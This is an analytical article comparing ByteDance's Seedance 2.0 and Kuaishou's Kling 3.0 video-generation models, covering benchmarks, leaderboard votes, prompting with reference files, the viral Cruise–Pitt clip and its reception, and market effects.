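ByteDance sped up 1.5 pro by as much as it had sped up Seedance 1.0. It mainly used distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one, and which Kuaishou also used for O1. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance first divided the path from noise to video into segments and trained the faster model on each, which alone gave a fourfold speed-up. The faster model takes fewer, larger steps, which tends to leave visible flaws, so in a later stage a second network trained on human preferences steered it away from them. Storing numbers at lower precision and splitting the work among several processors saved more time.

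Fast may take this trade-off further, but ByteDance describes it only as a faster version for uses where waiting time matters. Venice lists it as the lower-fidelity version.

### A fight scene from four files

Suppose a user wants to generate a 12-second video of a fight between a courier and a security guard on the roof of a car park. The user has drawn both characters, since the services restrict uploads of real people's faces. Two friends have rehearsed the moves in a gym while a third walked around them, filming on a phone.

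| File | What the user wants from it | What should not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| @Image1: drawing of the courier | Her face, yellow raincoat and the drawn style | Her standing pose and the blank background |
| @Image2: drawing of the guard | His face and grey uniform | His pose and background |
| @Video1: ten seconds of rehearsal | The blows, their order and the path of the camera | The friends, the gym and the squeak of their shoes |
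| @Audio1: twelve seconds of drumming | The tempo and the moments of emphasis | Any hiss in the recording |

The prompt might read: "The courier in @Image1 fights the guard in @Image2 on the roof of a car park at night, in the rain. She copies the movements of the person on the left in @Video1, and he copies those of the person on the right. Follow the camera movement in @Video1, but don't show its people or room. Use @Audio1 as the music and land the blows on the drumbeats. End with a close-up of the courier as she falls."

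The second sentence of this prompt is easy to forget. Without it, the prompt gives the model two characters and two performers but doesn't specify who should win.

The rehearsal and the drumming come from different recordings and won't line up, so generating video and sound together helps with the timing. The model can delay a punch slightly so it lands on a beat, and add the sound of the impact at the same moment. An editor working with silent footage would have to cut or stretch the shots to get the same effect.

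The model imitates the drum track rather than reusing it, so the music in the clip may differ from the recording. A user who needs the exact track can ask for a version without music and add the original in an editing program. The user may then need to adjust the blows slightly to keep them on the beat.

To show what happens after the fall, the user can upload the finished clip and ask for a continuation. Attaching the two drawings again would be sensible, because otherwise the model would have to reconstruct both faces from a rainy night scene alone.

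### The faults ByteDance admits

A fight is a hard test of the model's known weaknesses. ByteDance acknowledges small deformations and, in unusual cases, implausible movement. Both are most likely when the fighters grapple and one body hides part of the other. ByteDance also lists visual noise in fine detail, which could appear in the rain, and distortion and noise in the audio.

The model also has trouble keeping several subjects consistent, so in a scene with two characters, the guard might finish the fight with a different face or a yellow sleeve. If the two shout at each other, giving each line its own shot is safer than having both speak in one frame, because the model makes lip-sync errors with several speakers.

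Rendering text is another weak point, though ByteDance's own statements differ on it. The launch post lists text accuracy among the things to improve. Two months later, CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) praised the model's "strong text and graphic rendering abilities" and recommended it for explanatory videos. The two statements may be compatible, because the technical report rates text as fairly good in videos made from a prompt or an opening picture and less accurate when the model works from reference material. A sign described in the prompt may therefore come out better than one copied from a photograph.

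The launch post is also inconsistent about realism. In one passage, ByteDance calls close-up footage indistinguishable from real filming, and in another it lists "hyper-realism" among the model's shortcomings. The demonstrations can't resolve this, because ByteDance chose them itself, and The Decoder thought they were almost certainly the best of a larger batch. The clip of two figure skaters landing a jump together shows that the model can produce such footage, but not how many attempts it took, which a paying user also needs to know.

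## How the two models compare in tests

The most detailed comparison of the two models is ByteDance's own, and Seedance 2.0 wins nearly all of it. Independent voters also prefer Seedance, but by a smaller margin, much of which seems to come from sound. Kling 3.0 does best at keeping a supplied picture intact.

### ByteDance's benchmark

ByteDance developed its benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry. Software measures what the company regards as objective, such as whether movement stays stable. Experts from advertising and game production judge the rest without knowing which model made a clip. For storytelling, they check whether the camera work supports the story, whether the model has turned a vague prompt into a coherent plot, and whether lighting, costumes and sets belong together. They mark a clip down if, for example, the camera jumps to the wrong side of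 two actors, so that the actors seem to have swapped places.

The text-to-video prompts fall into 30 categories for the picture, from fine hand movements to long scripts, and 17 for sound, from Chinese opera to animal noises. Clips receive scores from 1 to 5. ByteDance counts a score of 3 or more as usable and 4 or more as satisfactory. *Seedance 2.0* gives these results for clips made from text alone:

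| Quality | Seedance 2.0, average | Kling 3.0, average | Seedance 2.0, satisfactory | Kling 3.0, satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 67% | 28% |
| Following the prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 51% | 21% |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 62% | 44% |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 62% | 10% |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 68% | 15% |
| Following audio instructions | 3.56 | 2.54 | 58% | 18% |

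The models are closest on aesthetics, where experts found 96 percent of Seedance's clips and 91 percent of Kling's at least usable. They differ most on sound. Kling also had trouble with written words. On prompts asking for creative lettering, it scored 2.00 for following the prompt, against 3.43 for Seedance.

In ByteDance's own test, the company's previous model, Seedance 1.5, came last of the six on motion with a score of 2.39, behind even Kling 2.6. Kling 3.0 came second on both motion and aesthetics, ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1.

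### How much weight the scores can bear

Still, ByteDance chose the prompts, the qualities to measure and the raters. It doesn't say how many clips or raters it used, how often the raters agreed, or whether Kling ran in 720p or 1080p mode.

The percentages imply that the test used 326 clips from each model. On motion, 67.18 percent of Seedance's clips and 28.22 percent of Kling's were satisfactory, which matches 219 and 92 out of 326. Their other picture percentages also fit that total. With samples of that size, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the 39-point gap.

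The same arithmetic gives only 315 clips for Sora 2 Pro and 289 for Veo 3.1, and ByteDance doesn't explain why the others are missing. Those services may have refused some of the prompts. If so, the scores leave out a failure that users would notice.

Results for single categories are much weaker evidence. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/7 or 1/14, which implies roughly 7 to 14 clips per category. For example, Kling beat Seedance on the aesthetics of surreal motion by 3.86 to 3.57, or 27/7 to 25/7. If there were seven clips, Kling led by a total of two rating points, and one more point for each of two Seedance clips would have erased the lead. The same caution applies to the many categories where Seedance leads narrowly.

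At least one published score is also below the scale's minimum of 1. Kling 2.6 received 0.56 for following instructions about animal sounds in image-to-video. ByteDance may have given zeros to clips with no usable sound, but it doesn't mention doing so. This score covers one category for an older model, but it shows that ByteDance didn't publish all its scoring rules.

The choice of languages could also have lowered Kling's scores, because Kling turns Indonesian dialogue into English. In image-to-video tests in Indonesian, it scored only 1.71 for following audio instructions but a respectable 3.57 for matching sound to picture. One would expect such scores if a character spoke well-synchronised English when the user had asked for Indonesian.

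This doesn't explain much of the overall gap, though. In text-to-video, ByteDance put what it calls "minority languages" in a separate category, which apparently had 34 of the 224 sound clips. Without that category, Seedance's lead on audio instructions would shrink only from about 1.0 points to 0.9. Kling also trailed in English, where it scored 3.33 to Seedance's 4.25.

### What the scores mean for retries

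A user who dislikes a clip can generate another, so the practical cost of a weaker model is extra attempts. Suppose a share p of its clips is good enough. The user always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. The expected number of attempts, N, is therefore:

N = 1 + (1 − p) · N, which gives N = 1/p

At the satisfaction rates for motion, a user needs on average about 1.5 attempts with Seedance (1/0.6718) and 3.5 with Kling (1/0.2822) to get one satisfactory clip. A studio that needs 40 clips for an episode would have to generate about 60 with Seedance and 142 with Kling. Two attempts with Seedance give an 89 percent chance of at least one satisfactory clip, while a Kling user needs seven attempts to reach 90 percent.

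The gap between the models depends heavily on the user's standards. If a score of 3 is enough, the average number of attempts falls to 1.03 for Seedance and 1.21 for Kling, a difference few people would notice. A studio making a commercial could therefore find the models much further apart than a creator making a quick joke for friends would.

Most users also need clips to follow the prompt, which only 51 percent of Seedance's and 21 percent of Kling's did satisfactorily. In the best case, where all of those clips also moved well, a user would need an average of 2.0 attempts with Seedance and 4.7 with Kling to get a clip with both qualities. If the two qualities were unrelated, the averages would be 2.9 and 16.5. The true averages probably lie between these figures, but ByteDance hasn't published how often the same clip succeeded on both.

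The formula also treats all prompts as equally hard, so it underestimates how many attempts users need. If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the prompts and 44 percent on the other half, its overall rate is 67 percent. The formula then gives an average of 1.5 attempts per prompt, but users need 1.7 because the hard prompts take a disproportionate share of the attempts. However, the formula also ignores that users learn from failures and can reword a prompt or add a reference picture, which can reduce the number of attempts.

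### Starting from a picture

Seedance also leads on all six measures in image-to-video, but the two models are almost tied on preserving the supplied picture. Seedance scored 3.31 on that measure and Kling 3.18, with about 91 percent of clips from each model at least usable. On motion, Seedance scored 3.35 and Kling 2.80. Motion was satisfactory in 44 percent of Seedance's clips and 12 percent of Kling's. The motion gap was widest in fights with visual effects, where Seedance scored 3.63 and Kling 2.25.

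Most of the results in Kling's favour also involve fidelity to a picture:

| Measure | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the first frame while copying a movement | 4.31 | 2.71 |
| Preserving the source picture in scenes of natural phenomena | 3.56 | 3.44 |
| Preserving the source picture with people of several ethnicities | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Preserving the source picture in everyday physical events | 3.13 | 3.07 |
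| Aesthetics of surreal motion | 3.86 | 3.57 |
| Following prompts about framing | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| Carrying out edits (scale of 1 to 3) | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Only the first of these gaps is large, and Kling's clips in that test also moved less. A picture is easier to preserve when there is less movement, which may explain part of Kling's advantage. Some customers may still prefer Kling's results, such as an advertiser showing a new shoe who would accept a dull camera movement but not a changed logo.

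### References and the count of supported tasks

In reference-to-video tests, ByteDance compared Seedance with Kling 3.0 Omni, the earlier Kling O1, and Vidu Q2 Pro from the Chinese company ShengShu. Seedance had a large lead over Kling 3.0 Omni on motion (3.24 to 2.36) and on matching the reference (3.03 to 2.37). Its lead was small on editing consistency (3.54 to 3.37), which measures whether an edit leaves the rest of the video unchanged.

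Results for editing were mixed. The three leading models carried out the requested edits about equally well, with Kling O1 slightly ahead of both newer models at 2.29 out of 3. But when an edit included reference material, Seedance 2.0 matched that material much more closely than Kling 3.0 Omni, scoring 3.79 to 2.71. Seedance also did better at leaving the rest of the video unchanged, scoring 3.75 to 3.09 in these tests. That gap is much wider than in the summary figures, and ByteDance doesn't explain the difference.

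ByteDance also counted which tasks each model can attempt at all. Seedance supports 20 of 22 and Kling 3.0 Omni supports 9.

| Group of tasks | Variants counted | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a subject | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Copying a movement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying a visual effect or creative idea | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Copying a style | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Editing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuing or extending a video | 4 | 4 | 0 |
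| Total | 22 | 20 | 9 |

The total exaggerates the difference because it depends on how finely ByteDance divides the groups. Copying an effect counts once alone, once with a picture of the subject and once with an opening frame. Seedance still has a clear advantage by group, at six to three.

The zero for continuing a video is also questionable, since Omni can generate the next or previous shot for an uploaded clip. ByteDance may have counted only tasks that have a dedicated feature, or judged that Kling's version didn't work well enough. ByteDance counts ten supported tasks for Kling O1, one more than for its successor, because it credits O1 with copying styles.

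Seedance supports video extension, but it scored only 1.93 out of 3 for carrying out extensions, with full marks on 32 percent of clips. Veo 3.1 scored 2.78, with full marks on 89 percent.

### The vote of April 2026

Arena, a website founded by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids many of the problems of a company's own test. Visitors see two clips from unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into an Elo-style score, a system that began in chess. If one model is D points ahead of another, the expected share of votes it wins against that model is:

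1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 was first in text-to-video with 1,450 points, 79 more than the best version of Veo 3.1. Under the formula, Seedance would win 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)), or about 61 percent, of the votes between them, compared with 50 percent if their scores were equal. Allowing for the margins of error, the share could be anywhere from 58 to 64 percent. Arena had marked Seedance's score, based on 2,702 votes, as preliminary.

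In image-to-video, Seedance led xAI's Grok Imagine Video by only 29 points, which corresponds to 54 percent.

A "rank spread" shows which ranks are plausible given the uncertainty in the votes. ByteDance notes that both scores had a spread of first to first and takes this as evidence of strength across different qualities. But voters choose one clip overall, so the scores can't show whether Seedance won on movement, sound or looks.

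#### Where Kling 3.0 stood

ByteDance reproduced only the top of each leaderboard, and Kling 3.0 doesn't appear in either excerpt. It was probably missing from the full text-to-video leaderboard too. On 6 March, Arena (2026) listed four Kuaishou models, the best with 1,221 points. The Arena leaderboard of 12 May also listed four, with almost identical scores, and the best had gained only about 50 votes, when a major new model would normally collect thousands. These look like older versions of Kling, so Seedance's lead of more than 200 points over them doesn't show how it compares with Kling 3.0.

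Image-to-video scores give a better indication. Kuaishou's best model had 1,290 points on the Arena leaderboard of 10 February. By 6 March, a new Kuaishou entry was in ninth place with 1,334. It is probably Kling 3.0, because Aigazine, a minor news site, lists "kling-v3-pro" among the leaderboard's models at about that time. If so, Seedance's 1,449 points a month later put it 115 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 66 percent of votes between the two. The comparison is rough because scores shift as new models join and more people vote.

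Seedance's lead did not last long. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives it 1,460 points in text-to-video, only 16 more than Alibaba's new HappyHorse-1.0. On 1 December, Seedance ranked seventh on Arena in both text-to-video, with 1,480 points, and image-to-video, with 1,479. Its text-to-video score had risen, but its rank had fallen because several stronger models, including Kling 4.0, had arrived. Kling 3.0 was not among the top 15 in text-to-video or the top 13 in image-to-video.

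### A direct vote, with and without sound

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also asks people to choose between unlabelled clips. Its rankings include both models by name and separate clips with sound from silent ones. In the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from about May 2026, Seedance 2.0 has 1,211 points and the best version of Kling 3.0 has 1,099. The 112-point gap means Seedance would win about 66 percent of votes between them. Each score rests on more than 6,000 votes and has a margin of error of about nine points.

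Without sound, Seedance scores 1,273 and Kling 1,250, so viewers would prefer Seedance in only about 53 percent of comparisons.

This is hard to reconcile with the size of Seedance's lead in ByteDance's test. ByteDance's motion scores imply that, for a random clip from each model, Seedance's would score higher 56 percent of the time and Kling's 11 percent, with the rest tied. Splitting the ties evenly gives Seedance 73 percent. The same calculation gives it about 69 percent for following the prompt and 61 percent for aesthetics. All three are well above the 53 percent that Seedance wins in silent votes.

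One reason could be that ByteDance used harder prompts, such as fights and long scripts, on which the models differ more. Experts may also penalise faults in movement that casual viewers miss. Or ByteDance may have chosen prompts that suit its model, intentionally or not. Whichever explanation is right, a user who plans to add music and dialogue later has less reason to prefer Seedance than ByteDance's numbers suggest.

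The votes also give some support to ByteDance's claim that better movement matters more to viewers than resolution. Seedance won at 720p against competitors at 1080p. With sound, the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 scored only six points more than the 720p version, and for Omni the difference was 18. But people voting on a website usually see clips in a small window, and resolution may matter much more for a film on a large screen.

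Seedance stayed in first place longer on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard than on Arena. It was still first in a version of the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from about August 2026, with 1,191 points, only seven more than MiniMax H3, whose weights anyone can download. According to *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Artificial Analysis now bases its ratings with sound only on votes from evaluators it has vetted, which makes manipulation harder but complicates comparisons with older rankings.

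### Academic tests co-written by Kuaishou's researchers

Two academic benchmarks from July 2026 tested both models, and Seedance came first in both. Members of Kuaishou's Kling team co-wrote both papers and had no commercial reason to favour Seedance, so these results are more persuasive than ByteDance's own.

*KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can follow a storyboard. Each model was given a prompt and between 3 and 12 pictures in order, and asked for a video in which each picture appears at the right moment. Software searched the video for matching frames, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its general quality with help from specialised programs. On 115 cases shared by six models, Seedance came first with 0.807 out of 1, followed by Google's Gemini-Omni-Flash with 0.744 and Kling 3.0 Omni with 0.738.

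Seedance led Kling in all six groups of measurements, though only narrowly in sound. Nearly half of its overall lead came from reproducing the pictures and placing them correctly. With detailed prompts, about 96 percent of the pictures appeared where they should in Seedance's videos and 78 percent in Kling's.

Neither model was more faithful in every test. Kling preserved the opening frame better in ByteDance's test when the model also had to copy a movement, but Seedance did better when it had to reach a series of pictures. A model can do well on the first task by changing little, while the second requires it to keep changing the scene and still arrive at the right image. Tang and colleagues found that Seedance can follow the pictures too strictly, which leaves it less room to fill in or refine what the user supplied.

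The other benchmark, *MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), tested how well models use reference images. Each model received three images, which might show one person from several angles or a person, an object and a place. The model had to work out which kind of set it had and combine the images in a video with sound. In the main test of 300 cases, some scores came from automatic tools and others from Gemini. On the cases that every model completed, Seedance ranked first overall and Kling scored slightly below Gemini-Omni.

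| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity to the references (0 to 1) | 0.610 | 0.616 |
| Assigning features and actions to the right subject (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.52 |
| Following visual instructions (1 to 5) | 4.71 | 4.45 |
| Following instructions about sound effects and music (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.71 |
| Speaking the requested words (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.86 |

Kling's small wins on sound contrast with its heavy defeats in ByteDance's test. ByteDance included dialects, opera and singing, which could explain some of the difference. Gemini also gave nearly every commercial model more than 4 out of 5 on these questions, so the scores don't separate the models clearly. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the choices of four human annotators and found strong agreement on which models win, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96.

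Seedance's safety filter blocked 18 of the 300 test cases, so its scores cover 282 cases, while Kling's cover all 300. Some of the videos Seedance made from pictures of real people had flaws around the face, which Zhang and colleagues think may come from its stricter safety processing. Because the scores leave out blocked requests, which are also failures for the user, they understate the trouble Seedance can cause someone who works with real faces.

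*ClayBench* (Kwan, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison without Kuaishou co-authors, tested Kling 4.0 instead of 3.0. When both models started from a picture, Kling 4.0 scored less than two points higher than Seedance 2.0 on a 100-point scale.

### Editing and hands-on trials

Other evidence supports Kling's reputation for editing. Some services sell Kling Video 3.0 Omni as "o3". *VEFX Bench*, an academic benchmark, tests whether editing systems make the requested change, produce a clean picture and leave everything else alone. It ranks Kling o3 Omni first of ten systems with 3.057 points, slightly ahead of Kling O1. Kling o3 Pro also came second to Grok Imagine Video in Arena's first ranking of editing models in March, according to *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*, a blog post by VO3 AI, which sells video generation. Seedance 2.0 probably wasn't in that ranking, because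 it wasn't yet on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard.

Journalists' trials are much smaller but can reveal problems that don't show up in averages. *Domestic Video Model Evaluation*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn on 11 February 2026, tested both models on seven tasks, including a crying scene with a real-looking person, an animated crying scene, a sports performance and a test of lip movements. The reviewers preferred Kling for cinematic quality. They praised its lighting, skin, facial expressions and control of a running figure, and noted details such as rain in the background. They thought Seedance was better suited to telling a story.

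In one task, the reviewers uploaded live-action footage and asked for a Disney-style animation. Kling produced a rather stiff result and reused the music from the original video. Seedance produced nothing, and the reviewers don't say whether the service refused the request or had a technical fault. A refusal is plausible because ByteDance restricts uploads of real people's faces, and the request also named a studio's style. The cause matters to users because trying again may fix a technical fault but usually won't get past a rule.

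## How both models drew attention in February 2026

Seedance 2.0 became an international news story within a week of its release, but Kling 3.0, which Kuaishou had announced a few days earlier, did not. The subjects of the clips probably mattered more than their quality. Many of the clips that spread furthest showed famous people and characters in scenes that no studio had filmed. Quality alone can't explain the difference, since viewers who compared silent clips only slightly preferred Seedance.

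### The Spring Festival race

DeepSeek, a start-up that makes language models, had become famous worldwide around the Spring Festival of 2025, which showed Chinese technology companies what a holiday release could achieve. Asia Society's briefing describes a crowded holiday period a year later. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were spending billions of yuan on "red packets", digital cash gifts that bring people into an app. Four robotics companies had official partnerships with the Spring Festival Gala, the televised holiday show. Observers were also waiting for new models from ByteDance, Alibaba and, above all, DeepSeek. Deep News' *Diverging Corporate Strategies in the Multimodal "DeepSeek Era"* lists two image models on 10 February alone, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0.

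Kling 3.0 therefore had little time to itself. Seedance clips began to appear within a week of its release.

### Kling 3.0 among AI filmmakers

Kling 3.0 attracted attention mainly from people who already made AI videos. Kling AI announced it on X, which China blocks, so the post was for users abroad. Subscribers with early access supplied many of the first demonstrations. AIography, a newsletter about AI filmmaking, reported that filmmakers were testing Kling's multi-shot feature against other models for consistency, though the lead story in that issue was a Seedance clip.

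Seedance 2.0 seems to have drawn more attention than Kling 3.0, but the gap is hard to quantify because coverage of Kling gives no view counts to compare with Seedance's. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from 18 February, treats both models as geopolitically important but mentions viral clips only for Seedance. Other coverage compared Seedance with Kling. Jungco (2026), in *ByteDance Launches Seedance 2.0 AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI, Google*, cites early users who thought Seedance matched or beat Sora 2 and Kling 3.0.

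Kuaishou restricted early access to its top subscribers, which must have limited the number of clips. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because ByteDance also began with a small group of users.

The companies' customers may explain more about how each model drew attention. When analysts asked about growing competition in March, Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said that models like Seedance 2.0 made AI video easier for general users and so enlarged the market, according to Deep News' *Kuaishou's AI Video Platform Kling Aims to Double Revenue This Year* (2026). He presented Kling 3.0 as a tool for professionals who need control and consistent characters. A competitor would be expected to say this, but it fits how Kling 3.0 spread. A consistent face across six shots mainly impresses people who have struggled to produce one.

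### Seedance 2.0 and the comparison with DeepSeek

Some of the earliest praise in China came from Feng Ji, head of the studio Game Science and producer of its 2024 hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Feng declared that the "childhood" of AI-generated content was over. Caixin reported that he and MediaStorm, a Chinese filmmaking channel, published reviews on 9 February. It also reported immediate alarm about deepfakes and the use of people's data for training.

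Reuters' *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral* (2026) reports that hashtags about Seedance had drawn tens of millions of clicks on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service. One video, with around a million views, showed the rapper Ye and the reality TV star Kim Kardashian speaking and singing in Mandarin in a palace drama set in imperial China. The video lasted two minutes, so it required at least eight Seedance clips, even at the maximum length. Another user made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, or about $45, according to Asia Society's briefing.

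State media encouraged the excitement. A popular hashtag from the state-owned Beijing Daily read "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded". The state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote in an editorial that Seedance had gone further than DeepSeek by winning admiration in Silicon Valley.

The comparison with DeepSeek describes the public reaction to Seedance 2.0 better than it describes the model. ByteDance kept Seedance closed, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's success also surprised Silicon Valley, while Chinese video models had already done well on public leaderboards. *Cinematic Sovereignty* reports that five of the top ten text-to-video models on Artificial Analysis were Chinese on 15 February, and that the ranking did not yet fully reflect Seedance 2.0.

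Some of the praise was also excessive. Asia Society's briefing cites an American developer who thought Chinese video models were "two full generations ahead" of publicly available American ones. In Arena's vote two months later, Seedance clearly led Google's Veo 3.1, but by much less than two generations.

Elon Musk replied "It's happening fast" to an X post praising the model, and his reply was widely quoted. Reuters took it as a sign that he was impressed, but he could equally have been commenting on the pace of AI in general. His company xAI had just launched a competing product, Grok Imagine 1.0.

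### The fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt

Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director, posted the clip that did the most to make Seedance famous outside China. The 15-second video, posted on 10 or 11 February depending on the time zone, showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop and shouting about the death of Jeffrey Epstein. Neither actor had taken part. Robinson described the input as "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2".

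The clip had 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* (2026). By 16 February it had over 5 million, according to Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026). If both outlets counted the same way, about three quarters of those views came after the first two days, when the clip was already causing a dispute.

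The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* traces the clip's success to a repost by Rhett Reese, a co-writer of the *Deadpool* films, who commented, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." Reese later said he was terrified, and that he and many people he loved could lose their careers.

Five million views is not extraordinary for a viral video. This one mattered because screenwriters, actors and studio lawyers were among the viewers.

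Other actors had appeared in Seedance clips earlier. On 8 February, the martial arts actor Scott Adkins came across a video of himself and joked, "I don't remember shooting this." RTÉ (2026) reported that users also made Spider-Man fight Captain America and wrote new endings for *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things*. These clips had an advantage over demonstrations with unknown characters because viewers already cared about the people and stories in them.

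Loose restrictions on what users could generate therefore helped the launch, whether or not ByteDance planned it. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, writes that the rollout felt like a viral stunt. *Cinematic Sovereignty* notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also allowed copyrighted characters when they first released image and video models, and suggests that the industry may do this to create excitement. The studios' legal letters then brought Seedance more publicity.

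### How Robinson made the clip

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, doubted that two lines of text could have produced the fight. Newsweek reported his objection on 20 February. He had found footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing what he considered the same choreography in front of a green screen. ByteDance had used the footage to demonstrate how the model could make an anime fight. According to Kotaku (2026), he also posted a comparison of the two videos on YouTube.

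Pajiba quotes Peterson as concluding that the clip came from a "video to video workflow", meaning that someone had given the model filmed movements to copy and pictures of the two actors for their faces. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* found the comparison convincing but could not confirm that the green-screen video was on Seedance's site, where many of the example links were broken.

Seedance can certainly work from uploaded files, and two lines of text could be enough to accompany them. Robinson's original post could then be literally true and still omit the most important part of the input. But he later asked whether he should "be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button", which suggests there were no other steps. The following month, he called the clip "a dumb joke" in an interview for The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026),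 which still describes a two-line prompt and a wait of minutes.

The matching choreography is Peterson's best evidence. His other arguments are weaker. He thought punches would land in a fully generated fight, whereas the punches in the clip miss, as stuntmen's do. But punches in real films miss too, so a model that learned from films would probably imitate them. He also thought that several camera angles meant several clips had been joined together, but Seedance can produce several shots in one clip, and Robinson's video was exactly 15 seconds long, the model's maximum.

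Robinson's other versions of the scene changed the dialogue, character details and camera angles but kept the same core choreography, according to The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning*. Two runs from a short text prompt would normally produce different fights, because each starts from different random noise. Robinson therefore probably used a video as a reference for at least some versions. That video could have been the stunt footage or the first clip he generated.

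No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* says the footage was not a traditional deepfake with faces pasted onto stuntmen. That and Peterson's claim could both be right, because Seedance generates new images of the people and the setting even when it copies a movement.

A record of the files Robinson submitted with the prompt would show whether he used a reference video. If the choreography does match, a filmed reference is the most natural explanation. Somebody would then have had to design, perform and film the fight, so the clip would be weaker evidence for the fear Reese expressed, that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from Hollywood's.

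Other creators also did more preparation than it first appeared. TechRadar's *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to* (2026) suggests that many claims that a video was made with a "single prompt" are somewhat disingenuous. Christopher Gwinn, who made a short 1960s-style comedy, credited some of the work to Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

### A Chinese director and Hollywood's response

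The Chinese director Jia Zhangke openly used Seedance for a short film, *Jia Zhangke's Dance*. In it, Jia and an AI copy of himself move through changing settings as they argue about whether AI films are polished imitations of human work or a new art form.

Pulliam-Moore, who otherwise calls Seedance a "slop generator", thought the film showed what a skilled director could do with it. The shots are short, but the editing makes them feel like parts of longer takes. People in the background sometimes vanish, and objects passing in the foreground help hide this. The film is therefore good evidence that Seedance is useful to an experienced director, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one.

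Public reactions in China were generally more enthusiastic than in Hollywood. Feng and Jia treated Seedance as a tool to work with, and state media treated it as a national success. The clips used Hollywood actors' faces without permission, and recent strikes had already made AI a central labour issue in the industry. Opinion in Hollywood was still divided. The actor Simu Liu said no martial arts fan would admire the fight, according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for "massive" copyright infringement*. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer on *Rick and Morty*, observed that people with unlimited creative power were mostly making fan fiction. Pitt himself later defended AI as a tool that could help films with budgets of $40 million to $90 million get made, according to Reality Tea's *Brad Pitt Defends AI as Debate Over Its Role in Movies Intensifies* (2026).

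### Share prices

ByteDance is privately owned, so investors who wanted to bet on Seedance had to buy shares in other companies. On Monday 9 February, shares in COL Group and IReader Technology, two online publishers, rose by the maximum their exchanges allow in one day. Both kept rising on Tuesday, according to Caixin. Investors may have expected AI video to make it cheaper to turn the publishers' stories into short dramas.

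According to Asia Society's briefing, Chinese AI stocks rose by up to 20 percent. That is also the most a stock can rise in a day on ChiNext, the Shenzhen market where COL trades, so the figure partly reflects the exchange's rules.

Kuaishou's shares moved in the other direction:

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Change that day | Hang Seng index that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | HK$69.30 | −2.7% | +1.8% |
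| 26 February | HK$63.60 | −4.1% | −1.4% |

Kuaishou's shares fell on 9 February while the wider market rose, and investors traded more than twice the usual number. It was the stock's seventh losing day in a row, according to Dow Jones' *Kuaishou Technology Stock Falls 2.7% in Hong Kong* (2026). The losses therefore began on 30 January, before either launch, so Seedance 2.0 may have made the slide worse but didn't start it. The stock also fell on all three days of Kling 3.0 announcements.

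Kuaishou's share price fell another 8 percent between 9 and 26 February, based on the later price in Dow Jones' *Kuaishou Technology Stock Falls 4.1% in Hong Kong* (2026), while the Hang Seng fell about 2 percent. Competition from Seedance could explain some of that difference.

Kuaishou's shares fell much further on 26 March, by 14 percent to HK$45.60. Yicai's *China's Kuaishou Slides as AI Spending Plans Overshadow Annual Profit Gain* attributes the drop to the company's plans to invest more, largely in AI. Seedance may have contributed indirectly, since part of the extra money was for the computing power Kling needed to keep up.

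## How the models reached users in China

People in China mostly make AI clips in one app and watch them in another, such as Douyin or Kuaishou. To generate a clip with Seedance 2.0, users had to open Jimeng, Doubao or another ByteDance product, while Kling 3.0 had its own website and app.

Reports often fail to distinguish the app where users make videos from the app where people watch them. Sacra's investor note *Seedance inside CapCut and TikTok* names both apps in its title, but it describes a user generating and editing a clip in CapCut, and people watching it on TikTok. Their Chinese counterparts have the same separate roles. Huanqiu did not include Douyin when it listed the places where people could try Seedance 2.0 at its official launch. In September, *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026) still described Douyin as an outlet for videos made elsewhere.

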